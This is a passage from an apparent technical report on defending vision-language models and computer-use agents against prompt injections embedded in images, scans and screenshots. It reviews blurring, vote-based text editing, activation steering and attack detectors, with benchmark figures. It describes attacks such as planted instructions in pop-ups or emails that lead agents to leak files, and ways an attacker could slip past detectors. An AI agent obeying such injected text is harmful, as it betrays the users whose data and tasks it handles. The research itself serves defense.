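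Rendering a document as page images protects against hidden text whether or not the model would obey it, because text that never appears on the page can't appear in a picture of it. Liu and Ming consider this the strongest defense against these files, provided that the service applies it every time. None of the 25 attacks worked on Gemini's web chat with documents of 1, 40 and 80 pages, which suggests that it was reading page images. At 120 pages, 21 worked. The service had apparently switched to extracted text, perhaps to save money, without telling the user.

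According to Anthropic's documentation, when a user uploads a PDF, Claude receives an image of each page together with the extracted text. An insurer that wants the protection of page images therefore has to convert the pages itself and send only the images.

An injected line that is visible on the page remains in the page image. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hidden injections, points out that a detector that inspects only the file's text can miss words in the pixels, while one that relies on OCR can miss words hidden in the file. An insurer could compare the file's text with the OCR output and flag differences, but that takes time. Rendering and OCR took Liu and Ming more than 20 seconds per academic paper, while a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in the PDF took less than 0.3 seconds.

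### How long the difference may last

If models resist commands in images because developers rarely train them to follow such commands, different training could remove the protection. *Render Before Reading* reports two tests of this. The first compared four models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. For Qwen3.5-9B, attack success rose from 2.4% to 69.0% with text but only from zero to 4.8% with images, which fits the theory. InternVL3.5-38B fits it less well, because attacks already succeeded 50.0% of the time with text and 2.4% with images before that training. Instruction training seems to widen the gap between text and images in some models without being its only cause.

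For the second test, the team turned 12,379 harmless instructions into images and trained three open models to follow them. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of attacks in images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points. The team did not train a comparison group on the same instructions as text, so part of the increase may come from extra practice at following instructions of any kind.

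Developers have good reasons to train models this way. People photograph handwritten requests, and agents that operate a computer have to act on what they see on the screen. *Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) describes a training set of 7,192 examples, half of which present the user's request as an image. In half of the examples, the request conflicts with the system prompt, which the model should then follow.

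Training of this kind may teach the model that words in an image can be a genuine request from its user, which would weaken the protection that rendering gives a claim form. It may also teach the model to rank those words below the operator's rules, which would help against any injected line that breaks a rule. An insurer that relies on rendering should therefore repeat its tests whenever the model changes.

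## Removing or rewriting the text in an image

Rendering protects an insurer only while its model tends not to follow instructions in images, and retraining can change that. Text removal doesn't depend on this tendency, because software removes the attacker's words before the model receives the image. But the software may also remove text the insurer needs, such as the policy number.

Defenses that remove or rewrite text in an image all follow the same steps. First, a text detector draws a box around each piece of text, which requires OCR to locate the words but not transcribe them. A rule or a language model then decides which boxes to treat: all of them, those that read like instructions, those that could affect the answer, or those that match a list. Finally, software paints over the chosen boxes, blurs them, fills them with a guess at the background, or replaces their text with other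 words. Software must do this before the vision encoder runs, because the encoder can spread a command's content across the page.

The attack is just as effective if the detector misses its text box. The rule can also pick the wrong box, in which case the model doesn't receive the printed line about receipts.

### When the task needs no reading

The simplest method is to blur all the text, which works very well when nobody needs the words. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on CLIP, the image classifier that once mistook an apple for an iPod, by overlaying a wrong label on photographs of 100 kinds of objects and animals. The paper's own defense, also called Dyslexify, changes the model instead of the image. It finds the attention heads (the parts of a network that carry information from one position to another) that concentrate on text, and stops them from contributing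 to the summary that CLIP uses for classification. It adds heads to the list until accuracy on ordinary images would fall by a full percentage point.

A reviewer suggested comparing this with plain OCR and blurring. The table gives accuracy in percent for five sizes of CLIP.

| CLIP size | Clean: no defense | Clean: blur | Clean: Dyslexify | Attacked: no defense | Attacked: blur | Attacked: Dyslexify |
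|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 74.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 68.5 | 66.8 |
| L | 79.8 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| H | 83.7 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 80.0 | 75.3 |
| G | 83.2 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 79.6 | 68.8 |
| bigG | 85.1 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 80.8 | 78.6 |

Blurring beat Dyslexify on attacked images at every size, by 2 to 11 points, and never lost more than 0.3 points on clean ones. But it has to run on every image, while Dyslexify alters the model once.

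The 0.3-point figure isn't evidence about forms, because a model can recognize a banana without reading. Much of the text in the original photographs is incidental, such as watermarks and copyright tags. Hufe and colleagues measured how well their altered models could read single words, and accuracy fell by 8 to 30 points, with the smallest model dropping from 55.5% to 25.0%. They advise against using these models wherever reading is useful. They didn't try the blur on that test, but it could hardly do better, since the test images are pictures of words.

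Changing the internals also helps full vision-language models less than it helps CLIP, because those models use the vectors for all the patches and not just a summary. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduced a better way to pick the heads, which beat Dyslexify on CLIP. On seven vision-language models, the same method raised accuracy on attacked images by 0.01 to 1.7 points.

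Hufe and colleagues did not run adaptive attacks, arguing that they weren't feasible because an attacker can't calculate which direction to change a word in, as they can with pixel values. But the search used against scanned documents didn't need that calculation, because a language model repeatedly reworded the text. Against a blur, the obvious approach is to target the text detector with lettering that it misses but the model can still read.

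### Two edits and a vote

Lu, Yin and Huang (2026), in *QuISE*, tried to remove the influence of planted text without losing text that matters. They began by asking what has to change. On 600 attacked images, two small open models answered 57.08% of the questions correctly, compared with 88.92% on the clean versions. Changing how the planted text looked, for example with a new font, a slight rotation or a light blur, raised accuracy to 64.64%. Changing what it meant, by scrambling letters, deleting it or substituting a vague word, raised accuracy to 86.57%. So a new look closed about 24% of the gap and a new meaning about 93%. (This doesn't contradict the success of blurring on CLIP. The light blur left the words readable, and the one in the CLIP test was meant to destroy them.)

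A second experiment, on 1,810 images, compared replacement words. The new word's relevance to the question mattered most. Whether the picture supported the word had a large effect on accuracy when the word was relevant, but little effect when it wasn't.

The resulting method, QuISE, works as follows.

1. The model lists the text it sees, and OCR software supplies the positions.
2. The same model selects the pieces that could affect its answer to the user's question.
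3. For each piece, the software finds two replacement words with different meanings. The model has to judge both irrelevant to the question and to the picture.
4. The software makes two edited images, one with each set of replacements.
5. The model answers the question on the original image (y₀) and on the two edited ones (y₁ and y₂).

The final answer is then

ŷ = y₁ if y₁ and y₂ are valid and equal, and ŷ = y₀ otherwise.

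Lu and colleagues tested the method on 8,558 attacked images. An answer is valid if it fits the task's format and is neither empty nor a refusal. The recovery rate is the share of attack-caused errors that the defense corrected. The harm rate is the share of answers that were right despite the attack and became wrong with the defense.

| Model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
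|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

A prompt that first asked the model to inspect the image for suspicious text recovered only 19–29% of the errors, and its harm rate was 2.3–13.0%.

The harm rate of about 1% covers only attacked images, and the questions there were about things visible in the picture. To test reading on unattacked images, Lu and colleagues used 500 questions each from TextVQA and ST-VQA, two collections in which the answer depends on text in a photograph. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL kept only 80.5% of its undefended score across the two, although its harm rate was 0.8%.

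The vote prevents a much larger loss of score. When the method took its answer from a single edited image, Qwen kept only 40.5% of its score. Deleting the selected text, instead of replacing it and voting, corrected slightly more attacks but kept 37 to 42 percentage points less of the score on the three open models. Requiring three edits to agree raised the share of its score that Qwen kept to 83.2% and lowered its recovery rate slightly, to 72.4%.

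### What the vote does on an insurance form

Suppose the dishonest claimant from the first section encloses a falsely captioned photograph of the damaged floor and forges an assessor's stamp on the form. The clerk asks three questions. The answers below are invented but follow the rule.

| | The floor | The assessor's figure | The inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the floor made of? | What damage did the assessor estimate? | Has an assessor inspected the damage? |
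| Planted text | Caption calling a laminate floor oak | Stamp giving €9,400 | Stamp recording a visit |
| Answer on the original (y₀) | Oak | €9,400 | Yes |
| First edit (y₁) | Laminate | €3,150 | No |
| Second edit (y₂) | Laminate | €2,700 | No |
| Final answer | Laminate | €9,400 | No |

On the floor, QuISE works as intended. The picture itself shows the answer, so the model answers correctly no matter which irrelevant word replaces the caption.

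The assessor's figure appears only in the stamp. Without the stamp, the model picks another number from the form, and that number changes with each edit. Because the answers differ, the method returns the original answer and the attack succeeds. The same fallback protects honest documents. If the stamp were genuine, €9,400 would be the right answer, and the rule cannot distinguish the two cases.

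The opposite happens with the question about the inspection. With the stamp removed, the model answers no both times, and the forgery fails. But removing a genuine stamp would produce the same two answers, so the insurer would also conclude that no assessor had visited an honest claimant. If the edits left a model guessing at random among m possible answers, two guesses would agree with probability 1/m, or one half for a yes/no question. Real models don't guess at random, and a model that can't find a stamp will probably answer no every time. Matching wrong answers like these may explain part of the lost fifth on the reading tasks.

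QuISE therefore helps most when the picture contains a second source for the answer. A false gas-pressure readout in surgery is a hard case because, as with the assessor's figure, the picture has no other source for the correct value.

The method also returns the original answer whenever one of its steps fails. This is sensible on clean images, but an attacker can exploit it by writing text that the OCR software misplaces or that the model considers harmless in step 2. The model has already read the attacker's text when it makes that judgment. Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on existing collections of misleading text, not on attacks adapted to it. Most of that text is closer to an injected claim than to an injected instruction, so the results also provide little evidence about how QuISE handles commands.

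### Blurring what looks like an order

Smart glasses send a model whatever is in front of the wearer, including signs that the wearer may need. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes TaCo-Guard, a filter that blurs only the text that looks malicious. TaCo-Guard passes each piece of text that OCR finds to a small language model, which rates from 0 to 1 how likely the text is to act as an adversarial instruction. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7.

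The researchers printed injected instructions, placed them in real rooms and took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses. The table averages their results over 12 models, the newest of which was Gemini 3 Flash.

| Attacker's aim | Attack success without filter | With filter | Highest rate for any model with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the assistant from analyzing the scene | 34% | 4% | 15% |
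| Send the wearer the wrong way | 37% | 3% | 12% |
| Hide a hazard such as stairs | 49% | 8% | 23% |
| Get an insulting or biased description of a person | 25% | 3% | 12% |
| Slant the description of an event | 12% | 2% | 15% |
| Get offensive language | 7% | 0% | 0% |

The filter worked on almost every model that was originally vulnerable. Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, followed every injected instruction of the first three types without the filter and 12–15% with it. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/26, so each combination of model and aim was probably tested on about 26 photographs, and one photograph changes the rate by nearly four percentage points. An average rate of 8% is still worrying for a blind person approaching stairs.

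Li and colleagues say the filter has a limited effect on normal use because it is selective, but they don't report task performance without an attack. This is a serious gap because public places are full of signs telling people to do things, such as use another exit or stay behind a line, and a blind wearer relies on the glasses to read them. A filter that classifies text by its wording can mistake such a sign for an attack, as it could the printed line about receipts on the insurance form. It could also let through a false sign that describes the path as level, since a description doesn't look like an order.

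An attacker can also write text meant to fool the filter, because the small language model reads the planted text to rate it. Li and colleagues chose their attacks for their effect on the assistant, not on this model. They call the defense a prototype and its evaluation preliminary.

They also tried a version inside the model, which compares the visual tokens of the original photograph with those of the blurred one and pulls the most changed tokens back toward the blurred version. On wrong directions, the only aim for which they report results, attack success was 7.6% on one model and zero on the other, the same as with the plain filter. This version still needs the blurred photograph, so these results give no reason to prefer it.

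### A robot that doesn't have to read

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) compared full masking with two gentler defenses. The model received an overhead photograph of a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three colored baskets, along with a command, such as to put a fruit in the blue basket. It had to write a plan for a robot arm, though no robot carried out the plans. The team put one of 20 printed notes on the table, each designed to make the model choose another item or basket.

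The warning told the model to ignore any instructions visible in the scene. The second check sent the photograph, the command and the proposed plan to the same model in a fresh call, and the model could correct the plan if it didn't match the command. Masking used a solid color to cover all the text that OCR found. Each attack success rate comes from 1,800 trials.

| Defense | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
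|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking all text | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Samarakoon and colleagues found that none of the defenses lowered task performance on photographs with a friendly but irrelevant note. This matches the blurring result from CLIP. The baskets differ in color, so the robot doesn't need the words to tell them apart. The team warns that the defenses could do harm where the job includes reading labels, such as those on warehouse shelves, kitchen packaging and medicines.

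Masking had no failures in 5,400 trials, but those trials reused 60 photographs, one for each note in each of three arrangements of the table. All the notes were printed on paper and lay in a standard position. The OCR software found this kind of text every time, but the trials didn't test it on handwriting on a crate or on letters that an attacker has shaped to escape detection. The team leaves optimized attacks to future work.

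The second check did much better here than the supervisor in the 2025 cancer experiment, which failed to help three of four models. The task was easier because a checker can tell that a plan naming the red basket violates a command naming the blue one without interpreting the photograph, whereas the cancer supervisor had to find the tumor itself. Most of the remaining failures involved notes that imitated an authority or a safety rule. A robot that ignored every safety notice would also be dangerous in a workshop with genuine ones on the wall.

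For a robot that sorts by color, masking is the best of these defenses, and it doesn't rely on the model to ignore the text. A warehouse robot has to read shelf labels, so the warning and the second check look more useful there. But the study's warning would have to help the model distinguish labels from instructions, and the study didn't test whether it does.

### What disappears from a medical scan

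Hospitals have removed text from scans for years, though to protect patients' privacy. A scan can have the patient's name and date of birth "burned in", meaning that the text is part of the image's pixels, and the hospital has to delete it before sharing the image. Hospitals' experience is the best available evidence of how removing text affects images that people expect to contain it.

The rest of the burned-in text is usually needed to interpret the image, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. The X-ray machine adds this text before sending the image, so no copy without it exists.

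Many tools remove far more than the patient's name. The tool in *De-Identification of Medical Imaging Data* (2024), which its developers tested on 262 ultrasound scans, covers every detected box that contains letters. It would therefore remove a lesion's width with its unit, along with the labels for the body part and side. Used against prompt injection, it would block any planted sentence that the detector finds, but the next reader would also lose the measurement and labels.

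*Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) describes a more selective rule. The software takes the patient's details from the file's header, the structured data stored with the image, and compares them with each piece of burned-in text. It deletes a piece if the similarity is above 49%. That threshold is low. A common measure of similarity is twice the number of matching letters divided by the total number of letters in both words. For a patient named Wright and a marker reading "RIGHT", this gives

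2 × 5 / (6 + 5) ≈ 91%

By that measure, Mr. Wright's scan would lose its side marker. Lowering the threshold catches more misread names but also deletes more harmless text. The rule also wouldn't remove an injected instruction, because it doesn't resemble the patient's details.

Both kinds of error occurred in a 2024 competition that the US National Cancer Institute organized. *Medical Image De-Identification Benchmark Challenge* (Pei, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of ten teams on real scans with invented identifiers. Some submissions left a first name or a date of birth in the picture. One painted over part of the anatomy. In another, the software removed the label "SEMI-UPRIGHT" as private information, although the patient's position affects how fluid and air appear on a chest X-ray.

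These errors barely affect the overall scores, which range from 97.91% to 99.93%. Of 581,265 required actions, nearly all concerned the header, and only 15 concerned hiding text in the pixels. The team with the best overall score got 11 of those 15 wrong. Another 29,471 actions required leaving the pixels alone. Four teams did this every time, while the other six made between 7 and 864 errors. Only one team made no error of either kind. As Pei and colleagues acknowledge, 15 cases are too few to rank the teams, but they are enough to show that a score above 99% is no evidence that a tool handles burned-in text.

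Other projects have had similar trouble. *Image deidentification in the XNAT ecosystem* (2025), by a group that took part in the competition, calls better removal of burned-in identifiers the most pressing open problem. *A pediatric wrist trauma X-ray dataset (GRAZPEDWRI-DX) for machine learning* reports that OCR was too unreliable to use without checking, so people looked through all the images and masked 97 by hand. The header field meant to indicate whether an image contained burned-in text was routinely wrong.

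Covering text also damages the picture around it. *From Redaction to Restoration* (Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that black boxes and heavy blurring change the brightness, texture and edges that image-analysis software relies on. Its system removes all text, stores it in a separate file, and uses an image generator to fill the gaps with plausible anatomy. That may be a good way to prepare training data. In a diagnosis, though, the filled patch would show tissue that no scanner recorded, and it could replace a small lesion under a label with no black box to show that part of the image was missing.

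Storing the text separately could still help with security, as with the device values in surgery. But the file would also contain any injected instruction, so the application would have to check each item before passing it on.

None of these projects reports how often a model names the wrong breast or misjudges a lesion after the label is removed. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiment on pathology slides with handwritten notes. Removing the notes would prevent the errors that false notes caused, but it would also lose the large gain in accuracy from correct notes.

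For scans, an application could reverse the privacy rule and keep only the text it can confirm. If the header gives the side, view and date, the software could leave matching labels in place and mask everything else, including any planted sentence. The header would also need protection, since a false word in the metadata misled the models in the 2026 melanoma study as badly as one in the image. A measurement that a sonographer added by hand may have no matching entry in the header, so the software would mask it too.

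## Screenshots: trained priorities and attack detectors

Software that masks every label it can't confirm might suit an X-ray, but it would hide the labels a computer agent needs to decide where to click. The agent takes a screenshot, chooses an action such as a click or a keystroke, carries it out, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes an early agent of this type, which used the same buttons, menus and text fields that people see. The button labels and error messages in its screenshots are embedded text.

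Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, write one step of this loop as

aₜ = π(p, hₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current screenshot, p is the prompt containing the operator's and user's instructions, hₜ is the history of earlier screenshots and actions, π is the model, and aₜ is the action it chooses. An attacker may control only a small part of xₜ, but each screenshot joins the history, so an injected instruction can affect later steps after it has left the screen.

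Suppose the insurance clerk asks an agent to read a claimant's email and enter the claim in the insurer's system. To finish the job, the agent has to follow on-screen instructions to sign in, fill in a missing field, and attach the receipts. The email may also contain an instruction to send the claimant someone else's file. When the model only had to summarize a paper form, it could treat almost every printed instruction as content, but here it has to carry out several instructions that its user never wrote.

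The sign-in page has no authority over the agent, but it supplies information about how the software works, and the clerk's request implies completing whatever steps the software requires. So the agent has to judge whether a step serves the request, and an attacker can make an injected instruction look like one that does.

### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases built around five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and email. The agent uses working, hosted copies of the sites. In each case, the user asks for something harmless, such as the cheapest pair of glasses, and the agent encounters an injected instruction during the task. The instruction appears in a pop-up on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and in a message or an email on the other two. About a quarter of the injections call for an unauthorized action such as changing a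 file, a fifth call for leaking private data, and the rest call for both.

The team recorded whether the agent attempted the attacker's task and whether it completed the task. Three language models read the log of each run and voted on both questions. The majority vote matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completion. The table shows completed attacks for some of the agents.

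| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, computer use | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, browser use | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, browser use | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |

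The computer-use agents ran on Anthropic's tool, which relies on screenshots and gives the model control of the whole machine. The browser agents ran on an open-source framework and could also find the injected text in the page's code, so their results don't measure embedded text alone.

Cao and colleagues credit Anthropic's training and an extra layer of defense for the lower rates in the first two rows. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested in both set-ups, only partly support this. With Anthropic's tool, it did far better on the three sites with pop-ups, but worse on Messenger and no better on email. The two set-ups were also tested on different cases, with only 23 Messenger cases across both.

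Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognized the attack in about two thirds of the Booking.com and BBC cases, but neither Claude model recognized it in more than 16% of the email cases. A request for a file from the user's computer looks odd in a pop-up on a news site, but requests for documents are common in email.

Another experiment changed only the user's request. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task 96.7% of the time when asked to reply to emails, and 16.7% of the time when asked to summarize them. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more fits the task. The clerk's agent is also in this more vulnerable position, because its job is to fill in forms and attach files.

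Warnings in the system prompt had no consistent effect, as in several of the document tests. Cao and colleagues also moved the injection from the first thing the agent saw to one of the last. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to early injections and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to late ones.

Every case in VPI-Bench contains an attack, so the benchmark needs a companion set of genuine prompts that the agent ought to follow.

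### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers can train a model to give some sources more weight than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), OpenAI researchers ranked the operator's system message above the user's message, and both above the output of tools, including web pages. The model learned from training examples to follow lower-ranked instructions that agreed with the higher-ranked ones and to disregard those that conflicted with them.

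For instructions planted in tool output, the researchers trained the model to give the answer it would have given without them. This teaches the model not to obey the instructions, but also rewards it for acting as if they didn't exist. Hermon and colleagues found this kind of suppression in their text experiments. An agent with the same habit might skip the on-screen message that receipts are missing.

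OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a rule that fits screens better. In its 2025 versions, text in images, attached files and tool outputs has no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions there as information. The user or operator can give such text authority, as the clerk with the penciled note would have to. Under this rule, the agent can read "attach the receipts" as a fact about the claims system and attach them because the clerk wants the claim entered. The request for someone else's file is also only information, and the agent doesn't need to act on it to do what the clerk asked.

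A model has to be trained to follow the rule, and role confusion is one way this training can fail. If an injected line looks like a system dialog, the model might give more weight to that style than to the tag that marks the line as outside text.

### What developers report about newer agents

The agents tested in VPI-Bench are now old, and developers report much lower attack success rates for some of their successors. These figures are hard to compare because each test counts attacks differently.

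Anthropic tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered, 8.0% succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards therefore reduced the success rate more than switching from Sonnet to Opus did.

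Such figures depend heavily on how many times the attacker tries. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested in a graphical interface with extended thinking on. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

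If the attempts had been independent, an attacker with a 17.8% success rate on one attempt would have reached 79% after eight, by the formula for repeated attempts in the section on page images. Reaching that rate took 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. The average for one attempt doesn't show this variation, and an insurer would want to know whether its own screens resemble the easier or the harder scenarios.

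Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8, with gains in areas including computer use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

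Zero out of 129 is a great improvement on the older results. If the scenarios were a random sample of those an agent might meet, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (by a standard rule of thumb, the upper limit is 3/n when n trials produce no successes). A browser agent may also read both a page's text and its appearance, so the zero doesn't specifically measure resistance to text embedded in images. Chen and colleagues, whose optimized images often worked on Claude Opus 4.7, didn't test Opus 5.

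TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through chat, and higher ones when they came through tools and outside content. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures measure security, but not how often an agent now stops at a genuine sign-in page or ignores an error message it should have acted on.

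### Steering the model from the inside

Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, correct a model while it is writing its answer rather than changing it permanently through training. They started from the idea that the user's instruction and the injected one compete inside the model, and looked for a sign of which one the model was following.

At each layer, a model represents its input and the answer so far as vectors called activations. Lu and colleagues took attacked inputs and added either the correct answer to the user's question or the answer the attacker wanted. They recorded the activations for both versions and trained a simple classifier on each layer:

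P = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the activation at the last token, w and b are numbers the classifier learns, and σ turns the result into a probability that the model is following the attacker. In most layers of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model, these classifiers were almost always right.

The vector w points from "following the user" toward "following the attacker", so subtracting some of it should push the model back toward the user. This worked best in the middle layers, but subtracting a lot also damaged the model's answers. The team found several directions that separated the two behaviors and searched for the mixture that best preserved correct answers to the user.

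The finished defense, ARGUS, has three stages. A classifier in the early layers first decides whether the input contains an injection, and ARGUS intervenes only if it does. ARGUS then steers the activations as the model produces each token. Finally, a classifier in the late layers checks whether the model is still following the attacker's instructions and, if so, replaces the answer with a refusal.

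The first token gets a push of fixed strength. After that, ARGUS uses the smallest push that will do the job:

a′ = a − s·w, where s = max(0, (w · a + b + τ) / ‖w‖²)

The margin τ is the typical distance of user-following examples from the classifier's dividing line. As a made-up example, let ‖w‖² be 1 and τ be 2. If the score w · a + b is 3, on the attacker's side, then s is 5 and the new score is −2, on the user's side by the margin τ. If the score is already −4, s is zero and ARGUS changes nothing.

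The table gives the results on images. The first two columns show how often the model answered the user correctly, and the third shows how often it carried out the injected instruction correctly.

| Defense | User's task, clean image | User's task, attacked image | Injected task | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 30.9% | 25.1% | – |
| Warning in system prompt | 42.7% | 38.2% | 10.7% | 6 ms |
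| Prompt to ignore instructions in the image | 49.4% | 24.5% | 31.5% | 2 ms |
| Random noise | 46.8% | 34.3% | 7.6% | 1 ms |
| Training to prefer the user's instruction | 40.7% | 41.1% | 2.3% | 0 ms |
| Removing the text with an image editor | 49.3% | 48.5% | 0.0% | 12,885 ms |
| ARGUS | 49.6% | 46.3% | 0.1% | 3 ms |

Training the model to prefer the user's instruction lowered performance on clean images by almost nine points, whereas ARGUS did not lower it. Text removal did slightly better than ARGUS on attacked images but took about 13 seconds. Without the final refusal stage, the injected task succeeded 4.3% of the time with ARGUS, so most of the protection came from steering and the rest from refusals.

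ARGUS also avoids a problem seen in the experiments on page images, where information from a command had spread to other patches. It acts on the activations that produce the answer, so it doesn't require the command's location on the page.

The clean score is less reassuring for screenshots because the team injected each instruction as a block of black text on white beside the picture, and the clean versions had no such block. The early classifier could therefore have learned to detect an added block of text, an attempt to give orders, or both. A fairer test would attach harmless text to some of the clean pictures, or use screens with genuine instructions. If "sign in to continue" sets off the early classifier, ARGUS will steer the model away from a step the user needs.

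All the test attacks asked the model to print random strings, and each input contained one instruction from the user and one from the attacker. The team assumed the attacker had no access to the model's weights and didn't adapt the attacks to the defense. An insurer can use ARGUS only on a model whose activations it can change, which rules out most commercial services unless the developer builds ARGUS in.

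### Looking for attacks before the agent does

A detector can work with any agent because it inspects the screenshot before the agent receives it. SnapGuard, from April 2026, is meant to be fast enough to do this at every step. It looks for one sign of an attack in the picture and another in the words.

1. The software converts the screenshot to gray and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel.
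2. It calculates how much those changes vary across the screen. A busy page has flat areas and sharp edges and scores high, while a plain page scores low. Du and colleagues expect attacks to lower the score, and set the threshold so that at most 5% of benign images fall below it.
3. It makes a second copy of the screenshot in which nearly white areas become nearly black. Pale text on a white background can become much easier to read this way.
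4. OCR reads both copies, and the software combines the results.
5. It searches the combined text for four kinds of wording: prompts to interact, requests for passwords and the like, invitations to follow a link, and attempts to override the agent's instructions.
6. It uses both signs to decide whether to block the screenshot.

The measure in step 2 is the variance of the gradient magnitudes:

φ(x) = E[‖∇x‖²] − (E[‖∇x‖])²

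where ∇x is the change in brightness at a pixel and E is the average over the whole screenshot. In the paper's examples, two benign images scored about 17,000 and two malicious ones 457 and 2,672.

Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard on 948 benign images and 2,185 malicious ones from eight kinds of attack. It detected 66% of the attacks on average. Its false alarm rate on benign images averaged 9%, with 4% on pictures containing text and 14% on screenshots, which is the relevant figure for an agent that reads screens.

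The main alternative to SnapGuard was GPT-4o prompted to look for attacks. It detected 55% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate that rounds to zero, but took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.81 seconds for SnapGuard. Results differed greatly between kinds of attack, which the averages don't show.

| Attack | SnapGuard | GPT-4o with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| VPI-Bench, computer use | 81% | 93% |
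| VPI-Bench, browser use | 82% | 89% |
| Posts by ordinary users (WASP) | 71% | 92% |
| Pop-ups | 70% | 84% |
| Added page elements (EIA) | 80% | 80% |
| Altered pixels in a page (WebInject) | 53% | 0% |
| Altered product pictures (VWA) | 75% | 4% |
| The same, seen in a screenshot | 13% | 0% |

The first five attacks deliver their instructions in words, and GPT-4o matched or beat SnapGuard on all of them. SnapGuard's higher average comes from the other three, which mostly work through pixel changes that carry no readable message. So GPT-4o was the better detector for embedded text, though it was slower and already an old model in 2026.

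Speed matters when an agent takes dozens of screenshots. Du and colleagues cite research in which delays above four seconds made these systems noticeably worse to use. A compromise would be to run SnapGuard first and send only flagged screenshots to the slower model. On clean screens, this would take 1.81 + 0.14 × 14.5, or about 3.8 seconds on average. It would also remove most false alarms, but it couldn't recover the attacks SnapGuard missed.

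### Which genuine screens look like attacks?

Login pages are likely to cause false alarms. They have a lot of empty space, which lowers the score for visual structure, and they ask for a password, which matches one of the four kinds of wording. Password resets, cookie notices, software updates and payment pages have much the same features, and emails with a link to a shared document would match too. Du and colleagues don't list the screens that caused false alarms, so these examples are inferred from the rules.

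When Du and colleagues left out the visual measure, false alarms fell from 9% to 5%, but detection fell from 66% to 49%. When they replaced the search for suspicious phrases with a small general language model, Llama 3 8B, detection dropped to 37% and false alarms doubled to 18%. The list of phrases did better than the model, but an attacker can try to word an instruction so that it matches nothing on the list. The researchers leave attackers who adapt to the detector for future work.

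False alarms also add up within a task. If each screenshot had an independent 14% chance of a false alarm, a task with 20 screenshots would have a 95% chance of at least one (1 − 0.86²⁰). In practice, false alarms would cluster because successive screenshots resemble each other, but an agent that repeatedly returns to a login page will keep setting off the detector.

*Reading Between the Pixels*, by Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco, suggests another signal that takes little compute. The team drew 1,000 harmful requests as images in various styles and sent them to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used embedding models, which turn pictures and text into comparable vectors, to measure the distance between each image and the words on it. The smaller the distance, the more often the attack succeeded, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93.

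This distance seems to measure mainly how legible the text is, and a clearly printed "submit claim" is just as legible as an attack. To separate them, a detector would have to compare the screen with known attacks, which would work only if new attacks resembled them. The Cisco images also contained only the harmful request, so they were quite unlike a screen full of menus.

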